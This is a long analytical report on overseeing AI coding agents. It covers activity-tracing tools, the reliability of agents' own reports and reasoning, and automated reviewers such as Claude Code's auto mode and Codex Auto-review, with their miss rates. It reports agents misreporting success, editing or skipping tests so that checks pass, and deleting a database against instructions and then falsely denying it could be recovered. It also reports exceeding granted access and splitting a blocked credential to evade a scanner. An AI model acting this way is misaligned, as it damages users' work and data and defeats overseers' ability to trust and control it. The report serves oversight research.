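An agent's work can have effects long after its last tool call. Suppose a separate program reads the results file from the test run every night and emails a report to customers. If the agent's changes put wrong figures in the file, the harm occurs hours after the session transcript ends. The agent didn't start the reporting program, so process ancestry doesn't connect them, and neither does a half-second window.

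One solution is to label whatever the agent touches. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) labels the agent's process inside the kernel, and the label spreads according to fixed rules. A new process inherits the label from its parent, a file receives it when a labeled process writes to that file, and a process receives it when it reads a labeled file. In the example, the label would pass from the test process to the results file and then to the reporting program.

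Cui and colleagues tested this with a script that wrote and renamed a file, which an independent program then read. Langfuse, a product that records agents' activity at the application level, captured the agent's part but not its link to the program that later read the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of four test set-ups. In one run, the independent program read the file tens of seconds after the agent's main work ended. Because the researchers designed the script to produce a known chain, the perfect score shows that the rules work as intended but does not measure their accuracy on a busy machine.

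Agent-Warden's marks identify the agent behind an action but not the prompt that led to it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links actions to prompts. Like AgentSight, it reads model traffic where it is unencrypted, but it also gives each new prompt a unique number and attaches that number to the processes, files and network connections that follow from the prompt. When the reporting program opens the results file, its actions carry the number of the prompt that led to the file.

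Bao and colleagues demonstrated AgentLoupe on two delayed effects. In the first, the operating system's scheduler ran a script that an agent had written earlier. In the second, a file from one session changed what an agent did in a later one. AgentLoupe traced both effects to their source. The researchers explain why AgentSight's design would make it miss these links, but leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

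Labels can also spread too far. If a backup program reads one labelled file, its later actions may carry the label even when they have nothing to do with the agent. Agent-Warden is designed to label too much rather than too little. For example, it labels a parent process when a labelled child ends, whether or not the parent uses the child's output. It can also lose labels when the machine restarts or runs short of memory. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label for each independent prompt, and users can make labels expire. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often it adds false links or misses true ones.

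| System | How it makes the link | What it can attribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExecWeave | One matching process shortly after a command | A process to a tool call | A false link when it misses the true process |
| AgentSight | Ancestry, timing and matching text | Actions by the agent's own processes to a model reply | Later effects through unrelated processes |
| Agent-Warden | Marks on processes and files | Later effects to an agent | No link to a particular request |
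| AgentLoupe | Numbered labels on processes, files and connections | Later effects to a particular prompt | Labels that may spread too far |

None of the four papers reports an error rate from real work. To measure one, researchers would have to run agents on ordinary projects, establish independently which request caused each effect, and count the links the tools got wrong or missed. Until someone does, a company can use these tools to decide what to investigate, but should be cautious about treating a link as proof of who was responsible.

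### What the recording costs

Monitoring slows a machine down, and the published figures range from almost nothing to a fivefold increase in running time:

| System | Measured by | Work performed | Time without monitoring | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecWeave | Wong and Chen | Three sizes of a fixed file and process workload | 0.09 to 4.1 seconds | 62% to 409% |
| AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | Three Claude Code tasks | 23 to 128 seconds | 0.4% to 4.9% |
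| AgentSight | Bao and colleagues | Three Claude Code tasks | 23 to 167 seconds | 1.7% to 4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | Bao and colleagues | The same three tasks | 23 to 167 seconds | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Cui and colleagues | 1,000 cycles of process and file operations | 1.6 or 8.3 seconds, depending on the machine | 0.2% to 3.5% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, mainly because the work differed so much. A coding agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, and monitoring hardly slows that part. ExecWeave's tests had no such waiting, and their timings included starting and stopping the monitoring. The 409% comes from a job that took less than a tenth of a second without monitoring, so the delay was under 0.4 seconds. In the largest test, ExecWeave added about 2.6 seconds to a 4.1-second job, which is still a substantial slowdown for work of that kind.

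The systems also record different things. Agent-Warden follows processes and files but not network connections, while AgentSight and AgentLoupe read the model traffic as well. The computers and the versions of Claude Code differed too. Results for the same system also vary between papers. AgentSight added 4.9% to a code-writing task in its developers' test but 2.5% in the test by Bao and colleagues, where the task took over four times as long.

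Small differences in running time may be noise, because an agent rarely does a task the same way twice. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with and without monitoring, and Bao and colleagues report averages over five runs. In one of Bao and colleagues' tests, AgentLoupe with its labels switched off appeared to make the work 0.1% faster, presumably by chance. Bühler and colleagues found no statistically significant slowdown from AgentSpy, but they could have missed a modest one because running times vary so much.

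Bao and colleagues provide the fairest comparison because they ran AgentSight and AgentLoupe on the same machine and tasks. The two tools slowed the agent about equally when it explored a code repository. When the agent compiled code, which involves many short processes and file operations, AgentLoupe slowed it by about six percentage points more than AgentSight did. That would add 36 seconds to a ten-minute task. The researchers attribute the extra slowdown to passing labels along, which AgentSight doesn't do.

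## Can the agent's own account of its work be relied on?

Machine records take effort to collect and read, so a supervisor short of time usually relies on the agent's own account of its work, which comes in three forms. The **closing report** is the message that ends a run, such as "Fixed the expired-session bug, all tests pass". A **request explanation** is the sentence or two that the agent may include when it asks for approval of an action. The **visible reasoning** is whatever the product shows of the text the model writes to work through a task before acting.

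The model writes all three from the conversation so far, and nothing in the process checks the finished text against the actual state of the machine. A report can be wrong because the model misdescribed a result, or because the result it needed was never in the conversation.

### False reports of success

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers were asked how often they encountered each of 12 problems, and 41% said they met false claims of completion "often" or "very often". That figure is a share of developers, and the share of reports that are false could be much lower. Someone who uses agents all day and meets one false report a week might reasonably call that often.

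Salerno and colleagues found that 62.6% of their 115 survey respondents doubted the actions agents claimed to be taking. Respondents chose from answers the researchers had written after their interviews, and the survey did not measure whether the doubts were justified. 73% also believed they fully understood what their agents did, so at least 36% must have given both answers. The two answers can be compatible. One interviewee trusted the tool but added, "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

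AI developers have begun to measure misreporting directly. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model summarises the transcript of a finished coding session that contains failures a user would probably miss, such as tests that did not pass. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model), reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

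How much this helps a supervisor depends on how often the work fails in the first place. Suppose one session in five contains such a failure, and every other report is accurate:

| Failures that the summary conceals | Sessions with a misleading report | Reports of success that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 65.2% | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| 4.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

At the higher rate, a supervisor should doubt every report of success. At the lower rate, checking each report by hand would rarely find a false one, so it would make sense to concentrate on work where a single false report would cause serious problems.

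Agents' reports are probably less reliable in real sessions than the second row indicates. Anthropic tested its own models, and the test covers only failures that appear in the transcript. If an agent never ran the program on a phone, it can honestly report success while the phone version is broken. The developers in Wu's survey would call that a false claim of completion, but it would not count as one in a test of honesty. The developers also used many products and models, so the 41% doesn't contradict the 4.6%.

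An agent can also stop early and admit it. The Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) gives figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In repeated programming tests, the model left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of sessions of medium and high complexity, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. The figures don't show how the model described the unfinished work. If an agent admits that it skipped the last part, the supervisor has to make a second request, but a false report that the work is done may cause much more trouble.

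An agent cannot report some causes of its poor work. The same article describes hidden limits that Anthropic placed on Fable 5 for its first two days in June 2026. They affected requests to develop advanced language models, about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic has since called this a mistake, and users now see a message when a request is blocked. During those two days, a developer could not have relied on the agent's closing report to explain why its help had become worse.

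### The Replit deletion

The best-known false account concerns data recovery. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a browser-based programming company, and posting about his progress. On about the ninth day, the agent wiped the live database, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing further without his permission. The database held records on roughly 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

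When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had deleted the data and had panicked after database queries came back empty. It also wrote that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, could not bring the data back. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data.

| The agent's claim | Independent evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the live data | The records were gone, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion | True |
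| A rollback could not restore the data | Lemkin's rollback restored it | False |
| It had panicked | None | Unknown |

The false claim was pessimistic, and people may be less inclined to doubt pessimistic claims. A user who believed it might have started to rebuild the database by hand. The confession made the claim more convincing, because an agent that had just admitted a serious error seemed to have nothing left to hide. But the truth of the admission was no evidence for the claim about recovery.

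However, no log could confirm that the agent panicked. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, in answer to an accusing question, and people commonly answer such questions with an apology that mentions panic. An investigator can use the explanation as a hint about what to look for, such as the empty query results, but shouldn't record panic as the cause.

Lemkin also complained that the agent had invented records and misreported test results. Replit then announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, a protection that works whether or not the agent describes its actions truthfully. Public information about the incident comes mainly from Lemkin's posts and screenshots and from Replit's response, so some details of the sequence of events remain uncertain.

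### Why passing tests are weak evidence

Tests seem like the obvious way to catch a false report, since a program either passes or fails them. In Wu's survey, 38% of developers relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing an agent's code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues told the agent to run the tests and show him the results, because the results were easier to review than the code.

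But the agent can often edit the tests too. In the running example, several quite different changes to the login code or its test would produce a successful run:

| What the agent does | Result of the test run | What would reveal the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the check for expired sessions | Pass | Other expired sessions also fail to log in |
| Changes the test so that it expects an expired session to work | Pass | The diff of the test file |
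| Marks the test as one to skip | No failures | The number of tests that ran |
| Makes `auth.ts` reject only the session used in the test | Pass | A new test with a different session |

Passing tests are weaker evidence that a fix is correct when the agent can change or evade the tests. Suppose 80% of an agent's fixes are correct and correct fixes always pass. If the agent cannot tamper with the tests and they catch 90% of wrong fixes, about 2% of the fixes that pass are wrong. If the agent instead forces through half of the fixes that would have failed, that share rises to about 12%, although the supervisor still sees only passing tests. These numbers are invented, but any ability to force a pass raises the share of wrong fixes among those that pass.

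Anthropic measures how often models cheat by giving them coding problems whose tests no legitimate solution can pass. A model can either cheat or report that it failed. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of the problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 45.0% and 37.5%. Telling a model not to cheat therefore helps, but a supervisor can't rely on it to prevent cheating.

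Ordinary tasks usually have a legitimate solution, so these rates do not measure how much everyday work involves cheating. They matter most when a request contains a hidden contradiction or depends on a service that is down, since the developer may not know that the task is impossible. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that its alignment tests now cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and acknowledges that the tests still have limits.

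Even tests written in good faith check only what someone thought to check. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) quotes a developer whose image model, built with Claude's help, still drew broken pictures after 24,000 training steps. "Tests passed, it all looked good from my side," he said. He suspected sabotage, which one failed project cannot establish, but his tests had plainly not measured the quality of the pictures.

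Another of Dhanorkar's interviewees suggested that developers could ignore the code entirely if a person took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the customer wanted. Writing tests that complete is very hard, but developers can easily move towards human responsibility for them, for example by keeping a set of tests where the agent can't change them.

### Explanations attached to requests

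Unlike a closing report, the explanation that accompanies a permission request appears on the same screen as the action, so the supervisor can compare the two before the action runs. If the explanation is "list old log files" but the command contains `rm`, which deletes files, the explanation is wrong.

Harder cases arise when the explanation is accurate but incomplete, as "Run the login tests" would be for `npm test`. One of Salerno's interviewees described approving an action with one expectation, only for the agent to do something different. A developer who cannot read the command has nothing to compare the explanation with, and is in effect approving the agent's description of its own request. (Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from auto mode's classifier, so that a persuasive explanation cannot sway it.)

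### What visible reasoning adds

An action log can show that the agent edited a test, but usually not why. The agent's reasoning may show whether it was correcting an error in the test, which a supervisor would accept, or making the test pass because it had failed to fix the code, which a supervisor would reject. Reasoning can also reveal a mistaken assumption before the agent acts on it, such as that a live database is a test copy.

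Studies from 2025 give reasons for caution about relying on an agent's own account. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", Anthropic researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model had evidently used it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning would have found a plausible argument for the answer but no sign of the hint's influence.

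However, these hints were easy, and a model may not need to write anything down to use them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment later that year with hints that took several steps to work out, and the models nearly always wrote out those steps. This suggests that visible reasoning reveals more about a complicated plan than about a simple influence, such as a preference for the answer the user seems to want.

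These models are long out of date, so their percentages don't apply to current agents. Newer models may also be better at hiding what they do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's November system card, notes that Mythos 5.2 showed stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, although Anthropic did not think them strong enough to overturn its risk assessment.

The supervisor may not see the full reasoning, because companies often display only a summary and sometimes nothing. One of Salerno's interviewees mentioned reasoning that disappeared once the final answer arrived. Among survey respondents, 42.1% sometimes skipped the reasoning or stopped reading it early because they lacked time, were tired or had too much text to read.

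Supervisors who read an agent's reasoning tend to check it against the agent's other statements. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees compared the reasoning with the agent's work and final summary, and was satisfied when the work matched "what it said". This check can reveal that an agent departed from its plan, but not that the plan, code and summary all rest on the same wrong assumption. Another interviewee gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but two models can easily make the same mistake. A third estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and that it sounded just as confident then as when it was right.

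### The case for reading it anyway

The strongest evidence in favour of visible reasoning comes from a 2025 OpenAI study. Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and found that it had learned to cheat, for instance by ending the program early so that the tests never ran properly. A second model, used to detect the cheating, caught about 60% of cases from the actions and their results alone, and about 95% when it could also read the reasoning, because the intention to cheat was often written there in plain language.

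Baker and colleagues also tried penalising the model in training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. How much a supervisor can learn from a model's reasoning therefore depends partly on how the company trained it, which customers can rarely check. A written plan to evade a test is a good reason to stop the run, but finding no such plan is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

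A disputed case from November 2026 shows how written accounts can both mislead and help. Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, accused Claude of deleting members' stated preferences about skin tone. Freedom Bunker summarises the timeline he published, which his engineer had compiled from Claude's work logs, workplace messages and the code history. As Kozloski tells it, Claude agreed to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy. A subagent then labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and shelved it, and another subagent added skin tone to that category. Claude told the engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay, but an agent deleted them hours later, and Claude reported that it had fixed "two real problems". Four weeks later, Claude drafted a message telling a manager that every preference was included.

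If the timeline is right, the closing reports misled the company for a month, and it could have discovered this at any point by checking the code history. But the code alone would have shown only a rule that discarded certain preferences. The subagents' written notes explained where the rule had come from.

There are good reasons not to treat the timeline as established. Kozloski chose which exhibits to publish, and a rival company's model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, summarised them. He had also asked that model to look for sabotage, which made it more likely to report some. Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage users' work. Its spokesman said that complaints about unfinished tasks arise because the model sometimes sticks too strictly to rules it has set itself during long jobs. The spokesman was not describing this case, but his explanation would fit Keeper's account at least as well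 as sabotage does.

### Which claims are cheap to check

A useful check draws on evidence that the agent did not write and could not easily have changed. Many common claims allow one that takes a minute or two of a person's time:

| The agent's claim | Cheap check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | Run the original tests on a clean copy of the new code | Whether the tests cover the problem |
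| "I only changed `auth.ts`" | List the changed files in version control | Files it doesn't track, and effects elsewhere |
| "The feature is finished" | Try each item in the original request | Unusual inputs |
| "The new version is live" | Look up the version on the running service | Whether the new version works |
| "The data cannot be recovered" | Restore a backup into a separate database | Changes made since the backup |

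A company can automate the first two for every run, so the developer sees the independent result beside the agent's report. One of Salerno's interviewees already followed a simple version of this rule, stepping in whenever an agent claimed to have done something without showing the changes.

Claims that something did not happen are much harder to check than claims that something did. To verify an agent's statement that it sent no data elsewhere, a supervisor needs a complete network record of the run. Blocking outside connections before the run starts is usually easier than verifying the claim afterwards.

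## How much checking can be handed to automated reviewers?

A program can examine every action an agent takes, at the speed the agent works. Coding-agent companies now use language models for this, to approve individual actions and to watch whole runs for signs of trouble. How much of the supervisor's work such a reviewer can take over depends mainly on its miss rate (the share of bad actions it lets through) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it flags).

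### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while unattended scripted runs still started in manual mode.

Suppose the subagent in the running example proposes `npm test`. In auto mode, the decision can take up to four steps:

1. The harness applies fixed rules. Besides the reads, searches and project edits that always skip review, it lets through commands that the developer's own narrow rules allow. The harness sets aside any rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python program, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip review.
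2. If no rule settles the matter, a fast filter gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it passes the command, the command runs.
3. If the filter flags the command, a second stage goes over the same material and reasons in writing before it decides. Most actions never get this far, which keeps the delay and cost low.
4. If the second stage also blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block. After repeated blocks, the harness turns to the person or, if nobody is there to ask, ends the run.

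The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block by default, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security or skipping a required review. They also define permission strictly, so "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

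Subagents need extra checks because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in their sessions, so anything the main agent requests would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over. It also reviews the subagent's actions when the subagent finishes, but by then it can only attach a warning to the results.

### What the classifier doesn't receive

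The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. Tool results include web pages and files that outsiders may have written, and instructions hidden in them could mislead the classifier as well as the agent. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the prose and the results, it caught less overreach, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to judge. It caught the most when it received only the tool calls, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

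The drawback is that the classifier can't check facts. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Commands that run existing code are a bigger problem. The classifier can judge a script the agent writes during the session, because the script's text is part of a tool call. But a test file that was already in the project never reaches the classifier, so `npm test` would look the same whether the tests were harmless or emptied a database.

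Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. The classifier now receives the current state of the repository before any command that could discard unsaved changes, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general solution. Its example is `make clean && make`, which clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project the command deletes only the build folder, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because each project has its own definition of "clean". The paper's system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the command with the network switched off and gives a reviewing model a short report of the effects. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. In one recorded case, a script that was supposed to check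 a project's dependencies read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside servers. The reviewer blocked it based on a 3.4 KB report drawn from a 165 KB record of system calls.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The same team built Caper and this benchmark, which may have favored Caper. On a benchmark from other researchers, Caper still did best, but the gap was smaller (6.7% against 14.8% to 21.2%). One of the six systems was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells.

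Caper switches the network off because restoring a snapshot can't retrieve data that has already left the machine. In the running example, the test would fail unless someone first allowed connections to its server.

### Which bad actions get through

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode on three sets of actions: 10,000 harmless real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

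| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. It may also be too low, because every case Anthropic used came from a session in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

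The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases some bad actions that the filter had stopped. The filter alone misses 6.6% of overreaching actions, and the two stages together miss 17%. The second stage therefore releases about 10% of all overreaching actions, or roughly three-fifths of those that get through.

Anthropic's explanation of the misses fits this. In most of those it examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the agent overwrites the shared history with a force push. The user authorized some tidying but didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the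 instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

A person would often face the same difficulty, since "clean up the PR" is vague, but the person who wrote the request knows what they meant. Developers can reduce these misses by stating limits in the request, such as "tidy the commit messages, but don't push".

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately vague requests. It missed 81% of unsafe actions across 128 scenarios about running and deploying software, according to Machine Heart's account of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier doesn't check, so every unsafe edit counted as a miss. Anthropic lets these edits through because developers can review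 them in version control, but that protects only developers who read the diff before the changed file takes effect.

The 81% figure applies to cases the researchers chose because they were hard, and the study dates from April, before Anthropic's later changes. The result is still a useful warning that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what is allowed.

### One real alarm in six

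Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when bad actions are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are bad. At the March rates, auto mode blocks about 8 of the 10. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. Only about one alarm in six is therefore real. The proportion changes sharply with the number of bad actions:

| Bad actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
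|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 1 in 49 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 1 in 6 |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 2 in 3 |

If 10 of 10,000 actions were bad, the fast filter alone would raise about 850 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 92 would be real.

Investigating every alarm would still take a person far less time than reading every action. Reading 10,000 actions at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours, while investigating 48 alarms at five minutes each takes four. But at the rate Zhu and colleagues measured, a hundred agents working without a break would produce 10,000 actions in about 39 minutes, and keeping up with their alarms would take about six people. Most of what those people investigated would turn out to be harmless, which tends to teach people to dismiss alarms quickly. They would never see the two bad actions that caused no alarm.

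OpenAI chose to let a separate tool, which reviews finished code, miss some additional problems so that it would raise fewer false alarms. OpenAI argues that people bypass a defence that is slow or raises too many false alarms, so a more sensitive reviewer can provide less protection.

Auto mode avoids most of this work by sending the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way. A false alarm then requires one retry instead of a person's time. But a real alarm may also go unnoticed. If an agent tried to delete a shared database and the classifier stopped it, the supervisor would probably want to know, but would find out only by reading the session or collecting refusals in a central log.

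Counting refusals doesn't show how many were justified. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, reports that about 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal. It presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

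### Harm in flagged sessions

Test cases can't show whether people who use auto mode end up with less damage. The closest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier. It found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

Because the study covered only flagged sessions, a difference in how often the two kinds of session get flagged could create such a gap. In this invented example, serious harm is equally common in both modes and every harmful session gets flagged:

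| | Auto mode | Manual approval |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 24 | 24 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 380 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 2.4% | 6.3% |

This could happen if the safety systems flagged many auto mode sessions for dangerous actions that the classifier had already blocked. Auto mode may also look worse than it is because each session may contain more actions, and so more chances for something to go wrong. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Outsiders can't correct for these differences because Anthropic published neither the number of sessions nor the share of all sessions that were flagged.

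People may also choose manual approval for riskier work, as one engineer at Gusto does for production infrastructure. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, starts from a sandbox. Codex can do whatever the sandbox permits without review, and a separate Codex agent reviews only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent continued in a safer way, and after three it stopped to ask the user, who would otherwise have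 had to decide on all 720 requests.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Reads, edits in the project, commands under narrow rules | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages and tool calls | Also the agent's messages and relevant tool results |
| Can it look things up? | It receives a few added facts, such as the repository's state | Yes, with read-only checks, though it rarely does |
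| When it stops the agent | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The right-hand column is based mainly on *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product. If the reviewer refuses an action, a user can approve one retry of it, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse again.

Codex's reviewer sees tool results, while the other company's reviewer does not. This lets Codex's reviewer confirm that "job abc123" came from a real list, but it also exposes the reviewer to misleading text in files. Deliberate attacks have fooled both companies' reviewers in testing, and neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees security.

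Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. It also approved 99.1% of real, user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. If users were right to approve all of these requests, its false-alarm rate on them was 0.9%. But users approve many prompts by reflex, so Auto-review may have been right to reject some of these requests and wrong to approve others.

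The published miss rates cover a wide range:

| Reviewer | Test | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Artificial attempts to send data out (Anthropic, March) | 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Artificial overreach (OpenAI, April) | 9.7% |
| Auto mode | Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic, August) | 11% |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of overreach (Anthropic, March) | 17% |
| Auto mode | Deliberately vague requests (Ji and colleagues, April) | 81% |

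These figures can't show which product is better because the cases differ too much. Auto mode's miss rate alone ranges from 5.7% to 81%. A company estimating its own miss rate should rely more on the test that most resembles its developers' requests than on the lowest published number.

Auto-review checks an action only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, so it misses damage to files the agent is allowed to change, and none of these percentages count that damage. OpenAI therefore recommends using it alongside a well-designed sandbox and other monitoring.

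### Watching the whole run

A reviewer that judges one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to use a credential to retrieve other systems' private solutions. After a scanner blocked the credential, the model split it into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Neither piece looked like a credential, so checking each one separately would have found nothing.

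OpenAI paused internal use of this model and added a monitor that reads runs in progress. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the run and decides whether to continue it. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, one of the misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

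In August, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out how the new system works:

- **Coverage:** Earlier monitoring concentrated on internal use of the most capable models and on their main training runs, and did not cover every run with tools. The new system covers all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the more capable Astra, it covers all use of tools.
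- **Detection:** Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces. Suspicious cases go to more powerful automated investigators, which read the actions, the available reasoning and the sequence as a whole.
- **Delay:** OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces in the system.
- **Human follow-up:** If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

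If both half-hours run out, an hour passes before anyone stops the agent. At 155 tool calls an hour, a hundred agents would make about 15,500 more calls in that time. Monitoring of this kind can cut short an attack that lasts for days, but it is too slow to prevent a single deletion. OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches.

OpenAI has since extended monitoring to customers. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitoring covers all tool use in the public version of Astra. The July and August posts give neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can judge how much activity the system covers but not how well it works.

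### Searching finished sessions

Models can also search stored transcripts in bulk for sessions that a person should read, or summarise what many agents did. Anthropic's study of flagged sessions used a model this way. OpenAI suggests that developers ask Codex to analyse past Auto-review sessions, which it keeps on their machine, before they change its permissions.

Automated reviewers' results need checking. In Anthropic's test of session summaries, described earlier, the share of dishonest summaries ranged from under 5% to about two-thirds, depending on the model.

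A company can measure an automated reviewer's false alarms by reading the sessions it flags. Measuring its misses is harder. Suppose the reviewer passes 980 of 1,000 sessions, and a person reads a random 50 of those 980 and finds nothing wrong. At 95% confidence, up to about 6% of the passed sessions, or almost 60, could still contain a problem.

### Errors that reviewers share

Adding a second reviewer reduces misses less when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If two reviewers each miss 17% of bad actions and their errors are unrelated, about 3% get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, the combined rate is 8.5%. If they make the same mistakes, it stays at 17%.

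Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared models' errors after allowing for the agreement that high accuracy alone would produce, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models in that study are now old, but if the trend has continued, a company gains less than it might expect by having one leading model review another. The same applies when the reviewer and the agent run on similar models, since the reviewer may accept the same assumption that misled the agent.

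Reviewers can also fail together because they read the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studied models that approved or refused payments. If three models check a payment against the same forged invoice, all three are likely to approve it. If one reads the company's own record of the supplier instead, it can detect that the bank account on the invoice is wrong.

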